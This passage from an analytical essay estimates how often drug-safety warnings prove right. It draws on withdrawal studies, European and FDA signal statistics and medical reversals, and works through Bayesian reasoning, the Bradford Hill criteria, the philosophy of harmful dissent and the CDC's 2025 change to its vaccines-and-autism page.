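The same study is more useful on delay. The median time from the first published report of the side effect to the first withdrawal was six years, and a quarter of products took 15 years or more. For products launched after 1960, the median was three years. Part of that drop may be due to the list ending in 2013, since a drug launched in 2005 could appear on it only if it was withdrawn within eight years. The dates also leave out warnings that never reached a journal. *Post-marketing withdrawal of anti-obesity medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016), a companion review, dates the first report on benfluorex to 2003, four years after Georges Chiche's warning.

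Deaths did not always bring quick action either. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2015), in *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs*, found 95 products that regulators or makers withdrew at least partly because of deaths, 79 of them (83%) on the evidence of case reports. Among the 81 products launched after 1950, 31 left the market in some country within a year of the first reported death, but 38 (47%) stayed for more than two years. The delay has not consistently shortened in 60 years. Some of the longest delays involved sedatives and other drugs that killed people who took an overdose. The delay averaged 13 years for overdose deaths and four for the rest, though regulators may reasonably treat overdose deaths differently from deaths at the normal dose.

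A long delay does not prove that a regulator was careless. The first report of a side effect often describes a single patient, and acting on every such report would take many useful drugs off the market. Whether a regulator should have acted sooner depends on how many first reports are false, which a count of withdrawals cannot show.

### Following first reports forward

Venning (1982), in *Validity of anecdotal reports of suspected adverse drug reactions*, took 52 first reports of suspected side effects from four leading medical journals of 1963 and checked what had become of them 18 years later. Five came from deliberate investigations of reactions that researchers had some reason to expect, and all five held up reasonably well. The other 47 were anecdotal. Venning considered 14 of them unlikely to be false alarms because of the type of reaction, such as one that appears immediately after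 a dose. The remaining 33 were harder to judge because the illness could more easily have been a coincidence.

Suspected side effects often get no follow-up. Onakpoya and colleagues cite a survey of 63 that appeared as case reports in five journals in 1997. Researchers never examined 52 of them in any detail, and controlled studies supported only three. The share that were right is about 5% if all 52 unexamined suspicions were false, and at least 87% if all 52 were true. Such a wide range is nearly useless as a base rate. But a language model that searches for studies of a suspected side effect and finds none should not treat the suspicion as refuted, because usually nobody has studied it.

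Dissent inside a regulator would be a good starting point for another forward count. *Disagreements Within the US Food and Drug Administration Regarding Approval* found 155 disagreements among staff reviewing new drugs between 2011 and 2015. Twelve were about whether to approve the drug at all, and in 11 of those the agency approved it but required further studies or a plan to manage the risks. Because the list includes every recorded disagreement, it should contain dissenters who were wrong as well as right. Working out how often the dissenters were right would mean following each drug for years.

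### From automatic alerts to formal signals

Regulators keep better records of signals than anyone keeps of letters to journals. The European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026) covers the EU's database of suspected side effects, which received about 1.77 million reports in 2025. The agency's staff closely reviewed 1,201 potential signals that year, each pairing a drug with a type of illness. Most came from automatic screening of the database, and most of the rest came from medical journals. Staff closed 894 of them (74%), kept 99 under watch, and passed 33 (2.7%) to the agency's safety committee. They were still reviewing the other 175 at year's end.

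The 894 were not all false alarms, because reviewers also close a potential signal when the label already lists the side effect or when several reports turn out to describe the same patient. The 2.7% is therefore the share that looked both new and credible enough for a full assessment.

Signals that reach the committee are upheld much more often. It assessed 60 in 2025, including 27 from national regulators. Of the 60, 26 led to a change in the product information, the European equivalent of the US label, and 12 led only to routine monitoring. One went to a wider review, and 21 were still open at the end of the year. The European Medicines Agency gives the success rate as 43%, but that counts open cases as failures. Among the 38 signals that ended in either a change or routine monitoring, 68% brought a change. The yearly figures for 2016 to 2025 add up to 318 changes and 196 decisions to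 continue routine monitoring, so 62% of those decisions brought a change.

An independent analysis of earlier signals gives a similar rate. *Characteristics of drugs safety signals that predict safety related product information update* (Insani, Pacurariu and colleagues, 2018) covers 300 signals that the committee assessed between September 2012 and May 2016. It excludes 128 of them, mainly because the signal had moved into another regulatory procedure or led to some other action. Of the remaining 172, 101 (59%) led to a change in the product information. The share of all 300 is 34%, but that figure counts many unresolved signals as false. Among the 172, the rate was 61% for serious events (95 of 155) and 76% for drugs no more than five years old (16 of 21).

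A confirmed signal may still be trivial, and the success rate of about 60% includes both trivial and serious signals. The changes in 2025 included a warning that the cancer drug afatinib can make eyelashes grow and another that the common antibiotic co-trimoxazole can cause circulatory shock.

The US figures are higher. In *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (2022), Dhodapkar and colleagues counted 603 potential signals that the FDA identified from its database of spontaneous reports and made public between 2008 and 2019. The agency had resolved 413 by December 2021 and acted on 322 of those (78%), nearly always by changing the drug's label.

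Automatic searches of patient records have a much lower yield. Norén, Donegan and colleagues (2025), in *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making*, describe a pilot search of British primary-care records. Reviewers examined about 500 statistical signals and closed more than 400 at validation, the first check. They fully assessed a few of the rest and found some late diagnoses and unsafe prescriptions, but no new side effects. Three recent FDA searches, for semaglutide and two other drugs, produced no new signals.

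The difference probably arises because a spontaneous report starts with a doctor or patient who suspects the drug, whereas a program searching health records compares a drug with a great many illnesses and will find some matches by chance. A European project cited by Norén and colleagues found more false positives in health records than in spontaneous reports.

This matters when someone shows a chatbot a paper with "signal" in the title. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* describes a sharp increase in papers that search public databases of spontaneous reports for unusual patterns, partly because the data are now easy to get. Such a paper may contain only an automatic alert. Unless the researchers examined the individual cases, a chatbot should count its finding among the 1,201 potential signals, not the 60 that the European committee assessed.

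### Counting drugs and treatments

Another approach is to follow every new drug, whether or not anyone has warned about it. In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. They counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings and FDA safety communications as safety events. Of these drugs, 71 (32%) had at least one event, and the median time to the first was 4.2 years. Only three of the 123 events were withdrawals.

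So new drugs commonly have a serious risk that nobody knew about at approval. A chatbot that says "the FDA approved it, so the serious risks are known" will be wrong about nearly one new drug in three. But this figure gives limited support to a critic who claims that a particular drug has a specific hidden danger, because the figure covers every kind of serious harm.

Later studies give different rates mainly because they count different things. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (January 2026) followed 52 cancer drugs that the FDA approved early, usually on less complete evidence, between 2011 and 2020. Of these, 36 (69%) had a later safety action, but that count includes ordinary additions to the "warnings and precautions" part of the label. Only six drugs (12%) received a new boxed warning. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*,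 a September 2026 review, cites an older estimate that a drug has a 20% chance of a new boxed warning or a withdrawal within 25 years. That estimate leaves out safety communications, which made up almost half of the events Downing and colleagues counted.

The closest count for the claim that an accepted treatment does not work comes from *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, by Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019). They found 396 medical reversals among 3,017 randomised trials, or 13%. A medical reversal occurs when a trial shows that an established practice is no better than what it replaced or than doing less. But 1,373 of the trials tested new practices, so by definition they could not produce reversals. Of the 1,644 trials that tested established practices, 24% led to a reversal.

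One example is the long compression stockings that hospitals put on stroke patients to prevent blood clots in the legs. In a trial of about 2,500 patients, 10.0% of those who wore the stockings had a clot, compared with 10.5% of those who did not. Adverse events affected 5% of the patients with stockings and 1% of the others.

The 24% can't be applied to medicine as a whole, because researchers are more likely to run trials of practices they already doubt, and leading journals may prefer surprising results. Only a third of the reversals involved prescription drugs. The rate is lower in cancer medicine, where *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* found 64 reversals in 1,542 trials (4%), or 13% of the 495 trials of established practices. Reversals are even rarer in official guidelines, at least in one specialty. *Recommendation Reversals in Gastroenterology Clinical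 Practice Guidelines* found that 10 of 129 guidelines had reversed a recommendation, and each guideline normally contains many recommendations.

### Why regulatory action is an imperfect test

Most of these counts treat a warning as right if a regulator acted on it. This is convenient because regulators' decisions are public and dated, but regulators sometimes act on false warnings and fail to act on true ones.

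Regulators may act as a precaution. Onakpoya and colleagues found that for some drugs withdrawn after deaths, nobody had clearly shown that the drug caused them. The legal standard for adding a warning to a US label is also loose. In the BMJ study *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals*, Dhodapkar and colleagues looked for published research on 82 FDA signals from 2014 and 2015. They found relevant studies for 57 of the resolved signals, but only 17 of those (30%) had at least one study that supported the FDA's action. Sentinel, the FDA's system for studying patient records, had been used to assess four of the signals, and none of those assessments supported the agency's action. The other warnings could still be right, because 70% of the publications were case reports or case series, which can rarely confirm or refute a signal. Dhodapkar and colleagues suggest that the FDA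 either had evidence it did not publish or should have investigated further.

If *p* is the share of formal signals that are true, and regulators act on 90% of true signals and a share *f* of false ones, then they act on 0.9*p* + *f*(1 − *p*) of all formal signals. In Europe, they act on about 62%. That would make *p* 65% if they act on 10% of false signals, 53% if they act on 30%, and 30% if they act on half. The record of decisions fits all three values, and choosing between them would take an independent test of which signals were true.

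Countries also reach different decisions about the same drug, and sometimes reverse their own. Of the 462 products that Onakpoya and colleagues studied, only 43 left the market worldwide, while 179 left it in just one country. Sweden withdrew the painkiller metamizole in 1974, allowed it back in 1995 and withdrew it again in 1999, though the drug's risks had not changed. When the diabetes drug troglitazone caused deaths from liver damage, Britain withdrew it, while the United States at first only required closer liver monitoring.

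The stated reason for a withdrawal can also be misleading. Onakpoya and colleagues excluded 75 products from their larger count because regulators' documents recorded a purely commercial reason. This is a sensible rule that helps keep out cases like Bendectin. But the maker of the antidepressant nefazodone also gave commercial reasons for withdrawing it, although European regulators had acted because it damaged the liver.

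If warnings are counted as right only once officials act on them, the base rate will understate how often dissenters are right whenever officials are slow or mistaken, which is when dissent matters most. Someone scoring warnings in 2005, for example, would have marked the one about benfluorex as unconfirmed, because France had not yet acted on it.

### How the answer depends on the reference class

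A reference class is the group of past claims that someone uses to set a base rate. Almost any claim belongs to several reference classes, and their base rates can differ greatly. For example, "This drug damages the liver" is an online claim, a claim about a new drug and perhaps a formal signal. Philosophers and statisticians call the difficulty of choosing among these classes the reference-class problem.

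| Kind of claim | Nearest count | Rough chance that it is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An online claim of a specific serious harm, with no evidence | None | A few per cent for a new drug, far less for a well-studied one |
| A published case report | Controlled studies supported 3 of 63; 52 went unexamined | At least 5%; upper limit unknown |
| An automatic alert | 33 of 1,026 completed reviews led to a full assessment | About 2% lead to a new warning |
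| A formal signal | 318 of 514 European decisions changed the product information | 30% to 65% |
| An unexpected imbalance in a trial | None | Perhaps a third |
| A claim that a treatment works, after one trial found no benefit | Later reviews sided with the treatment in 19 of 415 cases | 5% to 8% |
| A claim that several large studies contradict | None | Well under 1% |

The figures in the right-hand column are estimates, and those for classes without a count are judgements. Nobody has a list of all the claims people make online about drugs, or a record of how they turned out. But a post without evidence should hardly change anyone's opinion, so its claim is about as likely to be true as if nobody had posted it. That chance is small but real for a new drug, as the study of 222 approvals shows, and close to zero for a vaccine studied in more than a million children.

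The figure for trials comes from a made-up example. Suppose a trial compares 200 kinds of illness between patients on a drug and patients on placebo, and the drug causes five of them. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, chance will produce an apparent excess on the drug for about 2.5% of the other 195, or roughly five illnesses. A trial large enough to detect half of the real harms will also find two or three of them, so about one in three apparent harms will be real. An apparent harm is more likely to be real when researchers predicted it in advance, as Merck's scientists did with rofecoxib.

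The row on treatments uses the medical reversals again. Herrera-Perez and colleagues first identified 415 trials that seemed to show an established practice did not help, then dropped 19 because systematic reviews, which combine all the trials on a question, contradicted them. That is 5% of the total, or 8% counting only the practices for which a review reached a clear conclusion. A person who insists that a treatment works despite a negative trial is occasionally right. This is much less likely with ivermectin, because many trials have tested it.

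A narrow class usually fits a claim better than a broad one, but it contains fewer cases. The 76% success rate for signals about young drugs comes from only 21 signals, with a 95% confidence interval of about 55% to 89%. Choosing the class before looking at the rates also helps, because someone who wants to believe or dismiss a claim can nearly always find a group of past claims that supports their view.

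### A starting probability for a cluster of liver failures

Suppose a new drug has been on sale for two years. Doctors have sent the regulator a cluster of reports of liver failure in patients taking it. The label does not mention liver failure, and the regulator has not yet said whether it will investigate. Before anyone examines the individual cases, how likely is it that the drug causes liver failure?

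Even without the reports, a new drug would have about a 6% chance of turning out to have a serious liver problem. About 32% of new US drugs have a serious safety event within roughly 12 years, and liver damage was the reason for 81 of the 462 withdrawals (18%), more than any other type of harm. Multiplying the two percentages gives the 6%. The estimate is rough because it assumes that liver damage accounts for the same share of warnings as of withdrawals. It is probably too high for liver failure in particular, since some liver damage is milder.

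Liver damage is the most common reason for drug withdrawals, but this does not show that reports of liver failure are especially reliable, because we would also need to know how many false alarms concern the liver. If doctors report suspected liver damage more readily than other harms, it could be the most common reason for both withdrawals and false alarms.

At the other extreme, if the European committee had already taken up the cluster as a formal signal, about 60% would be a reasonable starting estimate, because it is close to the rate for all formal signals and for serious ones. The 76% rate for young drugs would justify a higher estimate, but the doubts about regulatory action favor a lower one.

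The cluster in the example falls between these two cases, because doctors suspected the drug but the regulator has not checked their reports. If it has an even chance of passing the regulator's first check, and about 60% of the signals that pass are real, a fair starting probability is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30% (odds of 3 to 7). The even chance is a guess. Only about 3% of the European agency's potential signals go on to a full assessment, but many of those are automatic alerts or side effects already on the label, and a cluster of a severe, unlisted illness should pass considerably more often. The starting probability could range from 10%, if the chance of passing is one in six, to 60%, if passing is certain.

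That 30% is the probability that the drug causes liver failure at all. It doesn't measure how many patients would be affected, which might be one in 500 or one in 50,000. For someone who has only read a post saying that the drug destroys the liver and knows of no reports, the starting probability is about 5%.

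## Evidence that separates a warning from misinformation

The 30% starting probability for the cluster of liver failures depends only on what kind of claim it is. Evidence about this particular drug should then raise or lower it, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio above 1 raises the odds that the claim is true, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

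The starting odds are 3 to 7, or 30%. Suppose the regulator's staff read the reports and find that most of the patients fell ill within two months of starting the drug and tested negative for viral hepatitis. If a real side effect is three times as likely as coincidence to produce such reports, the odds rise to 9 to 7, or 56%. Researchers then find in another country's insurance records that liver failure is several times as common among patients taking the drug as among those taking an older alternative. Doctors may have given the new drug to sicker patients, so suppose this finding is only four times as likely if the side effect is real than if it is not. The odds become 36 to 7, or 84%.

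Finally, 6,000 people take the drug in a new trial and none of them has liver failure. This result is stronger evidence against a common harm than against a rare one. If the drug caused liver failure in 1 patient in 10,000, a trial of this size would have no cases about 55% of the time. If the drug is harmless, there would almost always be none. The ratio is therefore about 0.55, and the probability falls to 74%. But if the claim is that the drug causes liver failure in 1 patient in 2,000, the trial would have no cases only 5% of the time, and the probability falls to about 20%.

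The ratios of 3 and 4 are judgements. Ratios of 1.5 and 2 would lower the final figure for the rare harm from 74% to 41%, so the estimate should be a range.

### Evidence that shares a source

Counting the same evidence more than once can make a warning look much better supported than it is. Suppose a journal publishes the case reports, a newspaper covers the article and a patients' group posts the newspaper's story. Giving each a likelihood ratio of 3 multiplies the odds by 27 and raises the probability that the drug is at fault to 92%. The right figure is still 56%. Once the case reports exist, the newspaper story and the post are about as likely to appear whether or not the drug is at fault, so each of those two has a ratio of 1.

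Other pieces of evidence overlap only in part. Doctors who read the newspaper story may report cases they would otherwise have ignored, so reports sent after it was published deserve less weight than those sent before. The starting probability can also overlap with the evidence. The 30% already accounts for doctors having reported a cluster, so only the details of the cases are new evidence.

Scientific papers can also share a source. Several early reviews of ivermectin included the same Egyptian trial, so a reader who counted each review as separate support counted that trial several times.

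### Likelihood ratios from European signals

The European signals that Insani and colleagues studied give rough likelihood ratios. Each ratio is the proportion of signals with a given feature among those that led to a change in the product information, divided by the proportion with that feature among those that did not.

| Feature of the signal | Led to a change (101) | Closed without one (71) | Likelihood ratio |
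| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three or more types of evidence | 18 | 2 | 6.3 |
| A known or proposed mechanism | 74 | 28 | 1.9 |
| Similar drugs have the side effect | 14 | 7 | 1.4 |
| The problem returned when a patient restarted the drug | 34 | 18 | 1.3 |
| The problem went away when a patient stopped the drug | 36 | 23 | 1.1 |
| Unusually many spontaneous reports | 40 | 31 | 0.9 |

The types of evidence were case reports, observational studies, clinical studies and preclinical studies, such as animal experiments. Support from three types made a large difference, but only two of the closed signals had it, so the figure of 6.3 is very imprecise. Support from at least two types made almost no difference.

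These ratios predict the European committee's decision, not whether the warning was correct. Singh and Loke point out that there is no accepted gold standard for judging that. The committee also knew about the proposed mechanisms when it decided, so the 1.9 may partly reflect how persuasive committees find a mechanism.

The low figures need care as well. Many signals reach the committee because a computer found unusually many reports, so a high number of reports can't do much to separate the signals the committee sees. The 1.3 for restarting a drug may be low because Insani and colleagues counted the feature as present if even one report described it, and one such report among hundreds may be a coincidence. A rare reaction that returns when a single well-documented patient restarts the drug is much better evidence.

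### The marks tried on known cases

Several marks that people use to recognise a sound warning go back to Austin Bradford Hill, a British statistician. In a 1965 lecture he set out nine viewpoints for judging whether an association is causal:

- strength (how large the association is)
- consistency (whether different studies find it)
- specificity (whether one exposure goes with one disease)
- temporality (whether the supposed cause came first)
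- dose response (whether more exposure brings more disease)
- plausibility (whether biology offers a mechanism)
- coherence (whether the claim fits what is known about the disease)
- experiment (whether removing the exposure reduces the disease)
- analogy (whether something similar has a similar effect)

*Assessing causality in epidemiology* (Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues, 2020) quotes the question behind Bradford Hill's list of viewpoints, whether there is "any other answer equally, or more, likely than cause and effect". A likelihood ratio gives a numerical answer to much the same question. Bradford Hill did not want people to use the viewpoints as a checklist, and *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality* calls it ironic that his lecture became famous as one.

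The next table applies eight common criteria, some from Bradford Hill's list, to one warning that proved right and one claim that proved wrong.

| Mark | Warning that proved right | Claim that proved wrong | Does it separate them? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Named product and outcome | Rofecoxib and heart attacks | MMR and autism | No |
| Data that others can check | Rofecoxib: critics used public FDA reviews | Ivermectin: the Egyptian trial collapsed when a student got the data | Yes, once someone has checked |
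| Timing | RotaShield: bowel obstruction soon after the first dose | MMR: first symptoms about six days after the injection | Only with a count of expected coincidences |
| Dose response | Rofecoxib: higher risk above 25 mg a day | Bendectin: McBride altered the doses in the rabbit experiment | Weakly |
| Plausible mechanism | Rofecoxib: less prostacyclin | MMR: a leaking bowel | Weakly |
| Replication by people with other interests | Rofecoxib: Merck's own APPROVe trial | MMR: Danish studies found no link | Yes |
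| A stated result that would refute the claim | Rofecoxib: critics asked for a new randomised trial | MMR: the 1998 paper expected cases to rise after 1988 | No |
| Revision after errors or contrary findings | Rofecoxib: Graham corrected the Kaiser study | HIV denial: Duesberg kept the theory after it failed its tests | Partly |

A claim has to specify a product and an outcome before anyone can test it, though specifying them doesn't make it true. No study could refute the claim that a vaccine "weakens the body", because the outcome is too vague to measure.

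Checkable data are most useful after someone independent has checked them. The 1998 MMR paper listed each child's symptoms and appeared transparent, but more than a decade passed before a journalist published a comparison with the children's medical records.

Timing is conclusive only when the harm began before the first dose, which rules out the drug. When the harm began after a dose, the timing means little if the illness commonly appears at that age, as autism does in the second year of life. Shimonovich and colleagues warn that confounding can easily produce a dose response. For example, if men who used more recreational drugs also had more sexual partners, AIDS would be more common among heavier drug users even though a virus causes it.

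The strength of an association is often more useful. A confounder can explain away a large association only if it is closely tied to both the drug and the disease, and researchers should be able to find a confounder that strong. In Frachon's study, the odds of having taken benfluorex were 17 times as high among patients with unexplained valve leaks, even after adjustment. The 43% increase in heart attacks among patients taking rosiglitazone was much easier to doubt.

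People can propose a mechanism for nearly any claim, and a true claim may have no known mechanism. Nobody in 1961 could explain how thalidomide stopped limbs from growing. Bradford Hill said that what is "biologically plausible depends upon the biological knowledge of the day". Biology is more useful for finding reasons to doubt a claim. Insani and colleagues describe a suspicion that adalimumab and infliximab, two drugs for inflammatory diseases, caused brain tumours. One argument against it was that their molecules are probably too large to enter the brain. A similar objection to ivermectin for COVID-19 was that approved doses leave far too little of the drug in the blood to match the level that stopped the virus in cells.

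An analogy with thalidomide badly misled people about Bendectin. Bradford Hill had argued that after thalidomide, doctors should be "ready to accept slighter but similar evidence with another drug" taken in pregnancy, and people later accepted such evidence against Bendectin. But Bendectin had little in common with thalidomide except that pregnant women took it. The analogy between benfluorex and fenfluramine was much closer, since the two drugs are chemically related.

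Bendectin's withdrawal also provided a crude experiment. According to *The First Daubert Motion* (2026), a post on a legal blog that sides with the company's experts, for several years roughly half of pregnant women took the drug, and the rate of birth defects did not change after it left the market. If the drug had doubled the risk, the overall rate should have fallen by a third, or by a fifth if only a quarter of women took it. The unchanged rate is good evidence that Bendectin was not a second thalidomide, but it can't rule out the 7% increase in the recent French figures, because an increase that small would have changed the overall rate by about 3% at most.

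Replication is the best way to tell a warning from misinformation, provided the studies don't share a weakness. Bradford Hill gave most weight to "similar results reached in quite different ways", and thought that repeating the same kind of study often adds little. The early ivermectin trials came from several countries and seemed to confirm one another, but many were small and poorly controlled. Merck's APPROVe trial was far more convincing because the company had reason to hope for the opposite result. A new warning usually hasn't been replicated yet, so a lack of replication in the first year is only weak evidence against it.

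A stated test is useful only if the person making the claim accepts the result. The 1998 MMR paper said that if the vaccine was to blame, cases should have increased after Britain introduced it. Later studies found no such effect, but Andrew Wakefield kept campaigning. Andrew Hill, who had reported a benefit from ivermectin, reanalysed the trials and reported that the benefit had vanished. Both men's original claims proved wrong, so willingness to revise shows how far to trust a person's next statement, not whether the first was true. If someone would call a vaccine dangerous whatever the studies found, their repeating it is no evidence either way (a likelihood ratio of 1).

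### Features found on both sides

Credentials don't help much in telling warnings from misinformation among the cases that become famous. Duesberg was a respected molecular biologist, and McBride had been right about thalidomide. A medical student exposed the Egyptian ivermectin trial, and a midwife was reportedly the first in Sydney to suspect thalidomide. Training makes someone less likely to misread a study, but a false claim needs a qualified supporter to become well known.

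The story of a lone hero against the establishment fits Frances Kelsey and Irène Frachon, but Wakefield's supporters also tell it about him. It also leaves out colleagues' contributions. Lenz needed Weicker's case histories, and Kelsey relied on the FDA's chemist and pharmacologist.

Conflicts of interest are just as widespread. A solicitor suing vaccine makers paid Wakefield, and lawyers suing Merck paid Joseph Ross, whose analysis of rofecoxib agreed with the later trial. Merck had the largest interest. A financial interest is a reason to look harder at how researchers chose the comparison group, cut-off date and outcomes, because it can alter the result through those choices.

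Officials deny nearly all false claims and many true ones, so a denial is weak evidence against a claim, although people often treat it as a sign that the critic is right. If officials deny 95% of false claims and 60% of true ones, a true claim is about 0.6 times as likely to be denied as a false one.

### The dispute over harmful dissent

Philosophers have looked for a rule to identify dissent that damages science. Biddle and Leuschner (2015), in *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt*, argue that some dissent holds research back by forcing scientists to answer the same bad objections repeatedly and making them afraid to defend their conclusions. They reject motive as the test because people who want money or fame often do good research, and outsiders can rarely show that someone wants nothing else.

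Their own account relies on inductive risk, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. The amount of evidence we should demand depends on what a mistake would cost, so the claim that a drug has no serious side effects needs more support than the claim that a batch of belt buckles is sound. On this account, dissent from a hypothesis is harmful if four things are true together:

- Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences.
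- The dissenting research violates established scientific standards.
- The research avoids risks to producers at the expense of risks to the public.
- The two kinds of risk fall largely on different people.

Biddle and Leuschner use research on bisphenol A, an industrial chemical that resembles the hormone oestrogen, as an example of a violated standard. About 90% of government-funded studies of low doses linked it to harm, and no industry-funded study did. Some of the industry studies used a strain of rat that barely responds to oestrogen, which made a reassuring result much more likely.

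De Melo-Martín and Intemann (2018), in *The Fight Against Doubt*, reply that the usual criteria for identifying bad dissent are flawed, and that the usual ways of fighting it may make things worse. Miller sets out their objections in *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?* HIV denial and the vaccine scares don't meet Biddle and Leuschner's third condition, because both went against the interests of drug companies. Biddle and Leuschner said only that their four conditions are sufficient, so these examples don't refute their account. But the account is of little use in medicine, because a safety critique threatens a producer almost by definition, so the account won't identify it as bad dissent whether it is right or wrong.

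The condition about standards has a different problem, which is that the two sides often disagree about whether anyone broke a rule. The pioglitazone trial investigators thought they were right to set aside the early bladder tumours, but Singh and Loke disagreed. Excluding people with a financial interest would not work either. Furman, in *The Fight against Doubt*, a review of the book, repeats its example of Paul Offit, a leading defender of vaccine safety who has investments in the vaccine industry.

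Miller tries to repair the account by arguing that dissent is inappropriate if it comes from a politically illegitimate process, spreads the risks of error unjustly, or uses standards of evidence outside a workable range. The last condition is the most useful. For example, in one experiment, almost all the ladybirds that ate a genetically modified corn had died after eight days. In the next experiment, the industry researcher stopped recording after seven days and concluded that the corn was safe. The VIGOR paper raises a similar suspicion because it used an earlier cut-off for heart attacks than for stomach events. A reader can check cut-offs like these without knowing anyone's motives.

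The condition about unjust risks is harder to apply. Mbeki thought AIDS drugs exposed patients to an unjust risk, while doctors thought the same about withholding them. Miller proposes adopting the view that is more likely to rest on knowledge. That is sensible, but it requires settling the medical question first, which the rule was supposed to help us do.

Another critique, *On epistemically detrimental dissent*, argues that the damage comes from skewed science combined with effective publicity. This fits the MMR scare well, since vaccination fell fastest after newspapers took up the story.

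The two sides also disagree about what to do. Intemann and de Melo-Martin (2018), in *Fighting Doubt by Promoting Warranted Trust*, want to build justified trust between scientists and the public instead of targeting dissenting views. Furman applies this to South Africa, where Mbeki suspected mainstream scientists of racism and so turned to people like Duesberg. Nash, in *In defense of "targeting" some dissent about science*, answers that leaving dissent alone can also be dangerous and that relying heavily on education has its own risks. Nash is right about the danger of doing nothing, but the critics' worry about silencing useful people is strong when the response is a general filter. A filter that blocked claims of vaccine injury in August 2010 would have blocked the first reports of narcolepsy after Pandemrix.

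A chatbot answering one question can say which standard a study failed to meet and how that could have changed the result. It usually doesn't need to decide whether the dissenter is harmful.

Biddle has also written about rofecoxib, and blames the way drug research is organised more than the dishonesty of individuals. Short-term commercial interests could shape the research because nobody with opposing interests had a formal role in it. The Kennedy Institute of Ethics Journal's *Editor's Pick* (2013) describes Biddle's proposed remedy, an adversarial FDA review that drops the pretence that science is free of interests and builds in dissent. In one version, rival groups of scientists would argue before a panel of scientific judges. An opposing team with access to the VIGOR data might well have found the three missing heart attacks before publication. But American courts are adversarial too,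 and the lawsuits over Bendectin helped drive a useful drug off the market even though the company won nearly all of them. Expert judges might do better than juries, but companies would still have to pay to defend safe drugs.

### When agreement among experts is evidence

Agreement among experts supports a claim only if they would probably have disagreed had the claim been false. A hundred specialists who all rely on one trial add little evidence beyond that trial, just as a newspaper story adds little to the case reports it is based on.

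In *Scientific Consensus and Expert Testimony in Courts*, Miller proposes three conditions for treating a consensus as a sign of knowledge. The experts must mean the same thing by the claim, different lines of evidence must appear to support it, and the experts who agree must be socially diverse. The last two are separate requirements. Even if many kinds of study suggested that passive smoking is harmless, we would stop trusting the agreement if we learned that every expert had ties to the tobacco industry.

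The consensus that HIV causes AIDS passes the test easily. So does the consensus that the MMR vaccine does not cause autism, which rests on studies of different designs from several countries. Miller argues that the consensus that Bendectin does not cause birth defects failed. Most human studies found no effect, but of nine animal studies from 1981 to 1988, four found harm, three did not and two were inconclusive. In 1985 nine toxicologists wrote a letter to a journal questioning whether the drug had been shown to be safe. American courts then increasingly refused to hear animal evidence, and the animal research nearly stopped. The agreement was therefore mostly among epidemiologists, and the courts that relied on it had helped to create it.

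Miller argues only that the courts could not treat the consensus as extra evidence, not that Bendectin was harmful. That argument is persuasive, but it has less bearing on whether the drug was safe. Animal experiments often use very large doses and produce many false positives, so four positive results do not offset a large body of studies in pregnant women. Someone who can read those studies loses little by ignoring the consensus, but anyone else has to rely on it and should ask how many separate kinds of evidence support it.

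### What a model can and cannot check

A language model with a search tool can do much of this checking. It can check whether a cited paper exists and whether its results match what the person says. It can look for a retraction, compare the claim with the drug's current label, and see whether five articles lead back to one study. It can also convert a relative risk into extra cases per 1,000 patients or estimate how many cases would occur by coincidence.

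A model without a search tool can't detect a retraction that came after its training. Even with one, it needs to check more than the paper itself, because later reviews may still include a retracted study, as one review of ivermectin did with the Egyptian trial. A retraction returns the odds of a claim to where they were before the paper, but it does not show that the opposite claim is true.

If a model can't find a paper, the paper may be invented, possibly by another chatbot, or it may be very new or poorly indexed. The model should say it could not find the paper and give it no weight for now.

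Fabricated data in a real paper are much harder to detect. Sometimes the paper contains a visible clue, such as an impossible date or totals that don't add up, but the clearest evidence against the Egyptian trial was in the raw data. The possibility of fraud also limits what any single study can show. Suppose honest researchers would get a striking result 40% of the time if a treatment works and 2% of the time if it doesn't, a ratio of 20. If there is also a 3% chance either way that someone would fabricate the result, the chances become 43% and 5%, and the ratio drops to about 9. An independent trial can remove that limit, which a more impressive result from the same team can't do.

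A model can't inspect medical records, unpublished trials or a company's internal e-mails, and it can't confirm what a person reports about their own illness. In November 2000, no search would have found the three heart attacks missing from the VIGOR paper. But a careful reader could have noticed that the paper reported heart attacks only as percentages, and asked for the numbers.

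## When official bodies and the evidence disagree

A drug regulator can often examine a company's trial files or interview a patient's doctor, which a language model can't do. This is the main reason to give an agency's position weight even when published studies seem to point elsewhere. But like agreement among experts, the position is weak evidence if it would have been the same whatever the facts, which is likely when a politician sets it. Since 2025 the US government has changed its positions on vaccines and on a common painkiller in ways that new studies do not explain.

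### The CDC's page on vaccines and autism

Until 19 November 2025, the CDC said on its website that vaccines do not cause autism. According to Good Morning America, the agency now calls that statement "not an evidence-based claim", on the grounds that research has not ruled out a link between autism and "infant vaccines". The CDC kept the old heading but added an asterisk and a note saying that the heading remained under an agreement with the chair of a Senate committee. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary and a long-standing critic of vaccines, told The New York Times that he had ordered the change himself.

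Medical and patient groups objected within a day. The American College of Physicians' *Statement from Leading Medical, Health and Patient Advocacy Groups* (2025) called the claimed link between vaccines and autism outdated and disproven, and the National Foundation for Infectious Diseases (NFID, 2025) called the CDC's new wording "a blatant falsehood". In December a WHO advisory committee reviewed 31 studies published since 2010 and again found no causal link.

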